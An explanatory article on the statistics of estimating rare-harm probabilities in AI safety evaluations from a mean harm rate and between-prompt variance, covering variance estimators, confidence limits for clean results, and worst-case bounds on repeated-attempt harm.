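# Estimating the probability of rare harms from a mean and a variance

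## What a mean and a variance say about harm

Estimating the probability of rare harms from a mean and a variance is a problem in applied statistics that arises in AI safety testing. A tester runs a system, usually a language model, on a set of inputs and reports how often it did something harmful and how much that frequency varied. Someone else then has to judge the chance of an outcome that never occurred in the test, such as fifty harms in one day or a single harm large enough to matter by itself.

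Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1, for example, reports a harmless response rate of 99.53% (± 0.08%) on harmful requests sent through claude.ai, the company's chat site, so 0.47% of responses gave some help with the harm. A ± of this kind normally describes how precisely the tester knows the average. Most of what follows depends on a different quantity, which is how much the risk varies from one request to another. Many evaluations report neither. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or solely on pass/fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals.

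The unseen outcomes matter because deployed models handle far more queries than tests do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary, puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. If a harm has a one-in-a-billion chance per message, a test of 1,000 messages has about a one-in-a-million chance of catching it. At 2.5 billion independent messages a day, the harm would occur about 2.5 times a day on average, and at least once on about 92% of days.

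### Rates, counts and sizes

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt (the text sent to the model) can lead to a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. The *harm rate* of a prompt, written p, is the probability that a single run produces a harmful output. A prompt with p = 0.02 produces about two harmful outputs per hundred runs. Jones and colleagues call the harm rate the elicitation probability.

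Harm rates differ between prompts. Their average is the *mean harm rate*, μ, which is also the chance of harm on one run of a randomly drawn prompt. The *between-prompt variance*, σ², is the average squared distance of a prompt's harm rate p from μ, and its square root σ is the standard deviation. For example, if nine of ten prompts never cause harm and the tenth causes harm on 10% of its runs, then μ = 0.01, σ² = 0.0009 and σ = 0.03. σ² excludes the chance variation between runs of the same prompt, which would remain even if all ten prompts had the same harm rate.

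Real prompts do differ this much. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword each of 309 harmful queries in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. For one query, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated harm rate of about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording.

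μ and σ also depend on the set of prompts. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 95.1% of the prompts in a benchmark on hate and toxicity. If every non-refusal counts as a harm, μ over those prompts is 0.049. But only about 0.14% of real conversations involve the topic, so the rate over ordinary traffic is about 0.00007. Estimating harm in deployment from test results requires either assuming that both involve the same kind of prompt or correcting for the difference.

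A *binomial* count is the number of harms in a fixed number of independent runs that all have the same chance of harm. Ten runs with a 0.1 chance each give one harm on average, and no harm 35% of the time. A *Poisson* count is defined by its average alone, with no fixed number of runs, and its variance equals that average. It closely approximates the binomial when there are many runs and harm is rare, with a known bound on the error. A *tail probability* is the chance that a count, or a size of harm, reaches a stated high threshold. For a Poisson count with mean 1, the chance of five or more is 0.37%. *Severity* is the size of a single harm, in money, casualties or another unit. A leaked password that costs $200 to fix and a leaked database that costs $2 million each count as one harm, but their severities are very different.

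The average number of harms differs from the probability of at least one harm, though the two are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues confuse them in a footnote, writing that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, "on average, would produce at least one harmful output each day". The average is one, but the chance of at least one is 63.2%, because some days have two or more harms and more than a third have none. Multiplying the number of runs by the rate approximates the probability only when the product is far below 1.

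### The running example

Suppose an evaluation finds μ = 0.001 and σ = 0.01. On average, one run in a thousand causes harm, and the standard deviation across prompts is ten times the mean. A harm rate cannot fall below zero, so no prompt's rate is more than 0.001 below the mean. The standard deviation can therefore be this large only if a small minority of prompts have rates far above the mean.

Now draw a prompt at random, run it once, and suppose the output is harmful. What is the chance that the same prompt causes harm again on its next run? It isn't 0.001, because the harm is evidence about which prompt came up. If prompts with rates of 0.2 and 0.002 are equally common, the harm is a hundred times likelier to have come from the riskier one. So each rate has to count in proportion to itself, and the answer is the average of p² divided by the average of p. The average of p² is μ² + σ²,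 which gives the *harm-weighted rate*:

b = (μ² + σ²)/μ = (0.000001 + 0.0001)/0.001 = 0.101

This means that a prompt that has failed once is on average about a hundred times more dangerous than a prompt picked at random. The formula also gives the right answer for the ten prompts above, where b = 0.1. Only one of them can cause harm, so any harm must have come from that prompt.

This calculation assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, only that runs on the same prompt are independent once its harm rate is fixed. But b is an average as well, and very different populations of prompts share it. Here are two, both with μ = 0.001 and σ = 0.01:

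- In a *concentrated* population, one prompt in 101 has a harm rate of 0.101 and the others have a rate of zero.
- In a *diffuse* population, about one prompt in 10,000 fails every time and all the others have a rate of about 0.0009.

In the concentrated population, a prompt that causes a first harm is certainly one of the bad ones, and it will fail again about one time in ten. In the diffuse population, the first harm is a fluke nine times out of ten, and otherwise it comes from a prompt that always fails. An engineer would want to respond differently to these two cases but can't distinguish them using μ and σ.

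### Four questions for the same two numbers

People use a mean and a variance to answer at least four questions about rare harm:

- How many harms will occur over many fresh prompts, each drawn independently and run once?
- How many will occur when harms share a cause?
- How likely is at least one harm when somebody tries one prompt many times?
- How large will the harm be in total?

The calculation is easy when each run draws a fresh prompt and produces one output from it, because it depends only on μ. The probability of harm in a run is the average of p, which is μ. Because the runs are independent, the number of harms in n runs is binomial with parameters n and μ, however much the prompts differ.

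If a run is scored 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, the variance of that score doesn't depend on σ. One part of the variance comes from chance variation between runs of the same prompt and averages μ − μ² − σ². The other part comes from differences between prompts and is σ². They add up to μ − μ², so a larger σ increases the second part and reduces the first by the same amount. In the running example, the parts are 0.000899 and 0.0001, and their sum, 0.000999, is the same as the variance would be if every prompt had a rate of exactly 0.001.

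The same thing happens with what Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harm when each of n queries is run once. Its formula is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which averages to 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ over independently drawn prompts. For the running example, that is 63.2% over 1,000 fresh prompts and 99.3% over 5,000. The probability of five or more harms among the 1,000 is 0.36%. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, aggregate risk can be high even when no individual query has a high harm rate, as one would expect when many small chances add up.

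That argument depends heavily on the runs being independent. Suppose instead that all 1,000 runs use one prompt, because a company built it into a product. The number of harms still has an expected value of one, but its variance is now nμ(1 − μ) + n(n − 1)σ², or about 101, compared with about 1 for fresh prompts. In the concentrated population, 100 out of 101 such products never cause harm and the other causes about 101 harms. So the chance of fifty or more harms is about 1%. With fresh prompts, it is below 10⁻⁶⁵.

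Weaker sharing of harm rates between conversations has a smaller effect, but not a negligible one. One of Anthropic's test suites covers influence operations, with ten conversations generated from each of sixteen scenarios. If harm rates varied between scenarios as they do between prompts in the running example, and the ten conversations from a scenario had the same rate, the number of harms in the suite would have a variance of 0.30, compared with 0.16 for 160 unrelated conversations.

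A shared cause can be something other than a prompt. For example, a faulty update might raise every harm rate for a day, and a σ measured across prompts on another day would not reflect its effect. To account for such harms, an evaluator has to separately measure the variance between days or between versions of the model.

The *k-attempt harm probability* is the chance that at least one of k independent runs on the same randomly drawn prompt is harmful. It equals 1 minus the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over prompts. For two attempts this is 2μ − (μ² + σ²), so the mean and variance determine it exactly. In the running example it is 0.0019. The chance that both attempts are harmful is 0.000101, compared with 0.000001 if every prompt had the same probability of harm.

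With three or more attempts, the formula also includes the averages of p³ and higher powers, which μ and σ don't determine. At 100 attempts, the concentrated population gives a probability of 0.99% and the diffuse one 8.6%. Identical prompts with p = 0.001 would give 9.5%. Differences between prompts therefore lower the chance that a randomly drawn prompt ever causes harm. But the harms are concentrated on fewer prompts, so a user who has one of those prompts is much worse off, and so is everyone else if that user shares it. One way to fill in the missing averages is to fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

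Angell and colleagues measured how much repeated sampling can change the results. They gave five models 313 plainly harmful queries. For each query, they first took the single answer a model produces when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, single answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
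| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The columns differ in decoding method as well as number of attempts, so the jump isn't due to repetition alone. Still, if each of the 313 queries had a harm rate of 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, practically all would have produced a harmful answer within 10,000 attempts, but about a quarter did not. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 differ little on single answers but widely after 10,000 attempts.

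μ and σ describe only the likelihood of harm, so they are not enough to estimate its total size. Yu and colleagues, following safety engineering, treat risk as severity times likelihood. Suppose two systems each cause one harm per thousand runs. Every harm from the first costs $1,000. Of every 1,000 harms from the second, 999 cost $1 each and one costs $999,001. The systems have the same harm rate and the same average loss, but only the second can ruin somebody in a single run. The relevant mean and variance are those of the losses, and even these can mislead when severity is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous harms account for much of the total. Most evaluations don't collect these data. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

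## Estimating the mean and variance from evaluation runs

An evaluator has to infer harm rates from counts of harmful outputs. To estimate μ and σ, the evaluator draws m prompts at random from the set of interest, runs each one n times under the same settings, and records k, the number of harmful outputs, for each prompt. The estimate of μ is the total number of harmful outputs divided by mn, the total number of runs. Estimating σ² takes more care because k/n varies between prompts partly by chance.

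### Counting pairs of harms

σ² is the average of p² minus μ², so the evaluator needs an estimate of the average of p². If a prompt has harm rate p, the chance that two of its runs are both harmful is p². Its n runs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and k(k − 1)/2 of those pairs consist of two harms. The fraction of pairs that are doubly harmful is therefore

k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)),

which equals p² on average. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, prove this, and the same result for triples and larger groups of runs. Averaging the fraction over all m prompts and subtracting the square of the estimated μ gives an estimate of σ².

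Suppose 1,000 prompts are run ten times each and produce ten harms in total. Three prompts cause one harm each, two cause two each, and one causes three. The estimate of μ is 10/10,000 = 0.001. The value of k(k − 1) is 0 for a prompt with one harm, 2 for a prompt with two and 6 for the prompt with three, so the sum over all prompts is 2 + 2 + 6 = 10. The estimated average of p² is 10/(1,000 × 90) = 0.000111, so σ² is 0.000110 and σ is 0.0105, close to the running example.

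The variance of k/n across prompts, a more obvious estimate of σ², is much too high here, at 0.000199. It equals σ² plus the average of p(1 − p)/n, and the second term comes from chance variation between runs. In the running example with n = 10, the second term is 0.0000899, so the variance of k/n averages 0.0001899 when σ² is 0.0001. The harm-weighted rate b would then be 0.191 instead of 0.101, and an engineer would expect a prompt that has failed once to fail again almost twice as often as it does. Reducing the overstatement of σ² to 10% takes about 90 runs per prompt.

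The pair-counting estimate has a small bias in the other direction, because the square of a noisy estimate of μ is on average slightly larger than μ². An exactly unbiased version starts from the sample variance of k/n, with divisor m − 1, and subtracts the average of k(n − k)/(n²(n − 1)). The correction hardly matters with 1,000 prompts (0.0001103 instead of 0.0001101 above), but it can matter with twenty. Both estimates can be negative when hardly any prompt fails more than once. Reporting zero is then reasonable for a single evaluation, but when averaging several evaluations it is better to keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros would push the average up.

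An unbiased estimate can still be very inaccurate. If one run out of 10,000 had gone differently, so that the prompt with three harms had produced only two, the pair-counting estimate of σ² would have dropped by 40%.

### How many runs per prompt

With one run per prompt, the formula for the average of p² becomes zero divided by zero. No other formula can replace it, because the variance of a single 0/1 score is μ(1 − μ) whatever σ is, as the previous section showed. Single runs can therefore be used to estimate μ, but they give no information about how harm rates vary. Two runs per prompt are enough to estimate σ² as well.

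With a fixed total number of runs, using more than two per prompt means testing fewer prompts. The table shows four ways to divide 10,000 runs among prompts from the concentrated population in the running example, in which one prompt in 101 has a harm rate of 0.101. The true values are μ = 0.001 and σ² = 0.0001. A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over many repetitions of the evaluation.

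| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error of μ | Standard error of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.00032 | no estimate |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.00033 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.00044 | 0.00008 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.00104 | 0.00012 |

Ten runs per prompt is the best of these for estimating σ², but the standard error of the estimate is still 80% of σ². Reducing that to 10% would take about 64,000 prompts with ten runs each. σ² is even harder to estimate for the diffuse population, because its variance comes almost entirely from one prompt in 10,000. About 90% of samples of 1,000 prompts contain no such prompt, and the estimate of σ² is then usually about zero. A sample with one such prompt gives an estimate about ten times too high.

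Repeated runs of the same prompt also give a less precise estimate of μ than the same number of runs on different prompts, because their results are correlated. Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt, here σ²/(μ(1 − μ)). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to benchmarks whose prompts come in families built from a common template, and calculates that families of ten with ρ = 0.1 have a design effect of 1.9. The running example has the same ρ and ten runs per prompt, so its 10,000 runs give about as precise an estimate of μ as one run on each of 5,300 different prompts.

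### What more runs reveal about the shape

If p is a prompt's harm rate, the chance of exactly k harms in n runs of a prompt is the average over prompts of pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, multiplied by the number of ways to choose which k runs are harmful. Expanding this expression gives no power of p higher than pⁿ. The results therefore depend on the distribution of harm rates only through the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ, called its first n *moments*. Two populations with the same first n moments produce every possible set of results with the same probability, so adding prompts cannot distinguish them.

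The concentrated and diffuse populations have the same first two moments, so an evaluation with two runs per prompt can't distinguish them. An evaluation with three runs per prompt can, because all three runs are harmful for about one prompt in 98,000 in the concentrated population and one in 10,000 in the diffuse one.

This approach is useful because it can estimate the distribution across a large population even when little is known about any single member. Tian and colleagues give the example of flipping many coins twice each. Two flips of one coin establish almost nothing about whether it is fair. But if heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails are equally common across all the coins, nearly all of them must be fair, since a mixture of biased coins with the same average would produce more matching pairs.

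To measure how accurately an estimate recovers the whole distribution, Tian and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Shifting the probabilities of 1% of prompts by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.001. A plain histogram of k/n has an error of order 1/√n, however many prompts there are. Their method estimates the first n moments and finds a distribution that matches them. Its error is at most π/n plus a term of order 3ⁿ n ln n/√m, which is small only when there are vastly more prompts than runs per prompt. No method can do much better, because for any estimator there is some population on which its expected error exceeds 1/(4n). They tried the method on 25,156 airline flights, estimating how often each was at least 15 minutes late. Using six or ten records per flight, they closely reproduced the distribution found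 from the full records, which had at least 50 entries per flight.

Matching moments stops working when n grows beyond the order of log m, because the high moments become too noisy. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, analyse an alternative that searches all distributions between 0 and 1 for the one that makes the observed counts most probable. (Fitting a beta distribution by maximum likelihood restricts the same search to one family.) Up to constant factors, the errors are:

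| Method | Error | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of k/n | 1/√n + 1/√m | any number |
| Moment matching | 1/n | up to order log m |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/n | up to order log m |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/√(n log m) | from order log m to just under order m^(2/9) |

Vinayak and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the maximum likelihood rates by more than a constant factor. Both theorems require independent runs with a fixed harm rate for each prompt. The last row covers only a narrow range of runs per prompt. For a million prompts, its upper limit of m^(2/9) is about 21 runs, though Vinayak and colleagues expect the result to hold up to about m^(2/3), or 10,000 runs.

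These guarantees are of little use for rare harms. With ten runs per prompt, π/n is 0.31, while the running example is only 0.001 away from a population in which no prompt ever causes harm, so an evaluator could satisfy the guarantee by declaring every prompt safe. The concentrated and diffuse populations are only 0.002 apart, even though harm in 100 attempts is almost nine times as likely in the diffuse one. Tian and colleagues say they study rates that stay constant as the population grows, and they contrast this with work on genetic mutations so rare that a sample may not contain them. The limit on moments, which holds at any harm rate, is the most important result for rare harms.

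### Few harms or none

Evaluations of severe harms often find no cases. If the mean harm rate is μ, the chance of seeing no harms in N independent runs, each on a fresh prompt, is (1 − μ)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit on μ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is about 3/N. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

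An evaluation that finds no harm in 1,000 runs therefore gives an upper limit of 0.3%, three times the true rate in the running example. The result can't support a much lower limit, because 37% of 1,000-run evaluations would find no harm at that true rate.

When k harms occur in N runs, the same reasoning gives the *Clopper–Pearson limit*, the rate at which k or fewer harms would occur only 5% of the time. It equals the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. One harm in 1,000 runs gives a limit of 0.47%, and ten in 10,000 give 0.17%. Some software instead reports a two-sided 95% interval, with 2.5% on each side, whose upper end is about 3.7/N when no harms occur.

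In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the Clopper–Pearson limit to certify control software trained by reinforcement learning when they cannot inspect its internals. They chose it because the true rate exceeds the limit in at most 5% of evaluations, whatever the rate and however small N is. The guarantee holds only if the trials are independent, so they restart the simulator from a new random state before every episode.

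Running the same prompt repeatedly breaks this requirement. If we run each of 100 prompts from the concentrated population ten times, the chance of seeing no harm is 52%, compared with 37% for 1,000 fresh prompts, so the limit of 0.3% would be too low. One safe alternative is to count prompts instead of runs. If none of the 100 prompts causes any harm, the chance that a random prompt causes at least one harm in ten runs is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. μ can't be higher than that chance, so 3% is a valid limit for μ too. This limit is ten times higher than 0.3%, and lowering it without more prompts requires an assumption about how harm rates vary. Kaur recommends modelling the variation with a beta distribution.

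Published results often leave out the counts an evaluator needs. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. The counts for those four prompts would have been enough to estimate μ and σ². If each of the four produced one harmful response, μ would be about 0.24% and the estimate of σ² would be slightly below zero. If all five responses were harmful each time, μ would be 1.2% and σ about 0.11. The card reports only that about half the responses were affected in one of the four cases.

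### Standard errors based on the central limit theorem

Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. For a harm rate estimated as p̂ from N runs, the usual 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N). If p̂ is zero, the interval has zero width, so 20 prompts with no harmful results would appear to show that the harm never occurs.

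Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this with five random seeds and checked how often the intervals contained the true rate. The nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often for smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also fell short of 95%.

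Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The *Wilson interval* uses the standard error implied by each candidate rate instead of the one implied by p̂, so it has a positive width even when there are no harms. The second is a Bayesian interval that starts with all rates equally likely and takes the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k + 1. Both came close to their nominal coverage in the simulations. When questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. They advise against the Clopper–Pearson interval because it is wider than necessary.

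That advice may not carry over to rare harms. Few of their simulated rates were close to zero, and when they fixed the rate, they used 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. It is easy to calculate the coverage directly for the running example, with 1,000 fresh prompts and a true rate of 0.001:

| Two-sided 95% interval | Chance that it contains the true rate |
|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 63% |
| Wilson | 92% |
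| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 98% |

The first interval does badly mostly because 37% of evaluations contain no harms, which gives an interval of zero width. The expected number of harms is what matters, and it is only one here, even though a thousand prompts would normally count as a large evaluation. The coverage of the other intervals goes up and down as N changes, so 92% isn't a general figure for either. Only the Clopper–Pearson interval is guaranteed to have at least 95% coverage, and some unnecessary width seems acceptable when the danger is in understating a risk.

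### What a clean result proves

An upper limit doesn't settle whether to release a model. Kaur treats this as a choice between two hypotheses: the harm rate is either an unacceptable p or an acceptable p/2. A clean result in N independent runs multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ᴺ.

The decision rule compares expected costs. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would cost L times as much as an unnecessary delay. Release is then the cheaper choice if the odds of the unacceptable rate, after the test, are at most 1/L. With L = 100 and even odds before the test, the clean result has to reduce the odds a hundredfold, which takes about 2 ln(100)/p runs. Kaur gives the required sample sizes for this and some weaker standards:

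| What the clean result has to achieve | p = 10⁻² | p = 10⁻³ | p = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the unacceptable rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Have less than a 5% chance of occurring at rate p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Reduce the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Reduce the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to meet the first three standards if the harm rate is 1%, but none of them if it is 0.1%. At the lower rate, a run with no harms multiplies the odds by only 0.77.

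The sample sizes in the first, third and fourth rows depend on the choice of p/2 as the acceptable rate. If the alternative were a model that never causes harm, about half as many runs would be enough. How much a clean result must reduce the odds depends on the odds before the test, which two reasonable people could estimate a factor of ten apart. The number of clean runs needed remains proportional to 1/p under these changes, so a harm ten times rarer always needs about ten times as many.

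Kaur also claims that when harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and p = 1%, the clean result does carry 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale, but both results favour the acceptable rate. The expected number of harms is about five at the unacceptable rate and between two and three at the acceptable rate, so a single harm is more likely at the acceptable rate. The comparison therefore does not show that a clean result could outweigh a failure that counts against the model.

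If an evaluator can do at most 100,000 runs, finding no harms can halve the odds only for harm rates above about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a harm at that rate would occur about 35,000 times a day. For rarer harms, Kaur argues that developers should stop relying on larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

One possibility is a more searching test, such as a red-team campaign, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. The same formula applies, with the campaign's chances of success against an unsafe and a safe model in place of p and p/2. In an illustration by Kaur, a campaign would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. A failed campaign would then cut the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would at p = 10⁻³. The campaign counts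 as one trial however many prompts the experts try, because each attempt builds on the ones before. These success rates are invented, and measuring the rate for unsafe models requires running the campaign on a model already known to be unsafe.

A clean result limits σ only by limiting μ. Because p² is never larger than p, σ² is at most μ(1 − μ). After 1,000 clean runs on fresh prompts, μ could still be 0.003, and σ could then be as high as 0.055, more than five times its value in the running example.

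## The range of probabilities that a mean and variance allow

An evaluator who knows μ and σ exactly still can't determine the chance of harm over many attempts, as the concentrated and diffuse populations showed. But the evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest chance that any population with those values could have, without assuming a shape for the distribution. In the running example (μ = 0.001, σ = 0.01), these limits are close together for three attempts at a prompt and very far apart for a thousand.

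### How many prompts can have a high harm rate

Three classical inequalities limit the share of prompts whose harm rate is at least some threshold t.

*Markov's inequality* uses only the mean, μ. Harm rates are never negative, so if a share s of prompts have rates of at least t, the mean is at least s × t. Therefore s is at most μ/t.

*Chebyshev's inequality* applies the same reasoning to the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A prompt whose rate is at least d away from the mean has a squared distance of at least d², so the share of such prompts is at most σ²/d². Setting d = t − μ limits the share above t, but the limit is loose because it also covers prompts far below the mean.

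*Cantelli's inequality* considers only the upper side:

share of prompts with p ≥ t is at most σ²/(σ² + (t − μ)²).

Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, give a short proof. With d = t − μ, it uses the curve

q(p) = ((p − μ + σ²/d)/(d + σ²/d))².

This is a square, so it is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever p ≥ t. Its average over all prompts is therefore at least the share of prompts with p ≥ t. Since p − μ averages zero and (p − μ)² averages σ², that average is (σ² + σ⁴/d²)/(d + σ²/d)², which simplifies to σ²/(σ² + d²).

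A population reaches this limit only if q equals 1 for every prompt above t and 0 for every other prompt. The only possible harm rates are then t and μ − σ²/d, and the mean determines how many prompts have each rate. *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis* (2026) uses the same argument to show that no other distribution reaches the limit.

The worst case depends on the threshold t. For t = 0.101, it is the concentrated population, in which one prompt in 101 has a rate of 0.101 and the rest have a rate of zero. For t = 1, it is the diffuse population, in which about one prompt in 10,000 always fails and the rest have a rate of about 0.0009.

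| Threshold t | Markov | Chebyshev | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | no limit | 55% |
| 0.05 | 2.0% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 0.101 | 0.99% | 1.00% | 0.99% |
| 0.5 | 0.20% | 0.040% | 0.040% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.010% | 0.010% |

Markov's limit is lower than Cantelli's for thresholds below 0.101 and higher for thresholds above it. The two limits cross at the harm-weighted rate b for any μ and σ.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses Cantelli's inequality, to train an agent so that the probability of its total cost exceeding a limit is at most ε. The method keeps Cantelli's upper bound on that probability below ε, which guarantees the requirement is met for any distribution of costs. For ε = 1%, the mean cost has to be at least 9.95 standard deviations below the limit. If costs were known to follow a normal distribution, 2.33 would be enough.

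### What the missing moments would add

An evaluator who knew all the moments of the harm rate p, meaning the averages of p, p², p³ and so on, would know its whole distribution. Harm rates lie between 0 and 1, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on that interval as closely as desired. The moments give the average of every polynomial, and therefore of every continuous function, and only one distribution has all those averages. Recovering a distribution from its moments is called the *moment problem*. For quantities with no upper limit, such as financial losses, different distributions can share the same moments.

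A mean and variance normally fit infinitely many distributions. Only the smallest and largest possible variances narrow these to one. If σ = 0, every prompt has failure rate μ, and if σ² = μ(1 − μ), every prompt either always fails or never fails.

These two extremes also give the limits for an evaluator who knows only μ. *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) derives them for safety-critical software, where a "demand" is an occasion when the software must act and a single failure may be catastrophic. For prompts, the k-attempt harm probability is at least μ, reached when each prompt either always fails or never fails. It is at most 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, reached when all prompts have the same failure probability.

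The gap between these limits is wide enough that a system with a higher mean failure probability can be less likely to fail over many demands. In an example from Strigini and Wright, one system has a mean failure probability of 10⁻⁴ with hardly any uncertainty, and it has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 demands. Another has a mean a hundred times higher, 10⁻², but almost all of that comes from a 1% chance that it always fails, so its chance of failing within 1,000 demands is about 1%.

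Knowing σ as well should narrow the range, though Strigini and Wright note that it doesn't generally close it.

### Limits on the k-attempt harm probability

The exact limits for given μ and σ follow from *Jensen's inequality*, under which the average value of a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards) is at least its value at the average input.

For the lower limit, write a prompt's chance of at least one harm in k attempts as p × g(p), where

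g(p) = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

Averaging p × g(p) over prompts is the same as counting each prompt in proportion to its harm rate, averaging g, and multiplying by μ. With that weighting, the average harm rate is b. Since g is convex, its weighted average is at least g(b), so

lowest k-attempt probability = μ g(b) = (μ/b)(1 − (1 − b)ᵏ).

A population has this value if every prompt that can cause harm has the same rate, b, and the rest have a rate of zero. The concentrated population in the running example fits this description.

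The upper limit comes from weighting prompts by 1 − p, their chance of a harmless output. The average harm rate is then

a = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(1 − μ) = μ − σ²/(1 − μ).

Just as b is the expected harm rate of a prompt that has produced a harm, a is the expected harm rate of a prompt that has produced a harmless output. The chance of no harm in k attempts is (1 − p) × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, whose second factor is convex. Its average is therefore at least (1 − μ)(1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹, which means that

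highest k-attempt probability = 1 − (1 − μ)(1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹.

Here, every prompt has a rate of either a or 1. In the running example, a = 0.0009 and one prompt in 9,981 has a rate of 1, so this is the diffuse population.

For two attempts, both formulas give the exact value from the first section, 2μ − μ² − σ². They separate from the third attempt on:

| Attempts | Range if only μ is known | Range if μ and σ are known |
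|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10% to 0.20% | 0.19% |
| 3 | 0.10% to 0.30% | 0.271% to 0.280% |
| 10 | 0.10% to 1.00% | 0.65% to 0.91% |
| 100 | 0.10% to 9.5% | 0.99% to 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% to 63.2% | 0.99% to 59.4% |

At 1,000 attempts, knowing σ raises the lower limit tenfold but hardly changes the upper one, so measuring the variance helps very little if an evaluator is worried about the worst case. As the number of attempts grows, the lower limit stops rising at μ/b, or one in 101, because at least that share of prompts must be capable of harm to produce this mean and variance. The upper limit approaches 100%.

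A larger variance also does not always mean a lower chance of harm. If σ were 0.02 instead of 0.01, with the same mean, the chance of harm in 1,000 attempts could be as high as 45%, compared with 1% for the concentrated population, where σ is 0.01.

A related question is how many runs it takes, on average, for a randomly drawn prompt to cause its first harm. For a prompt with rate p, the expected number is 1/p. Álvarez-Nodarse and Castillo (2025), in *A note on lower bounds for numerical series*, found the lowest possible average of the reciprocal of a positive quantity, given its mean, variance and maximum. With a maximum of 1, their bound is

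(1 − μ − σ²)/(μ − μ² − σ²),

and the population that attains it again has rates of only a and 1. In the running example, the average wait is at least 1,111 runs, compared with 1,000 if all prompts were identical. It has no upper limit, because some prompts may hardly ever cause harm.

### Why the same two populations keep appearing

The concentrated and diffuse populations give the limits for every k of 3 or more. This follows from the third derivative of the chance of harm, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is k(k − 1)(k − 2)(1 − p)ᵏ⁻³. This derivative is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so a quadratic curve can meet the graph of the chance of harm at most three times.

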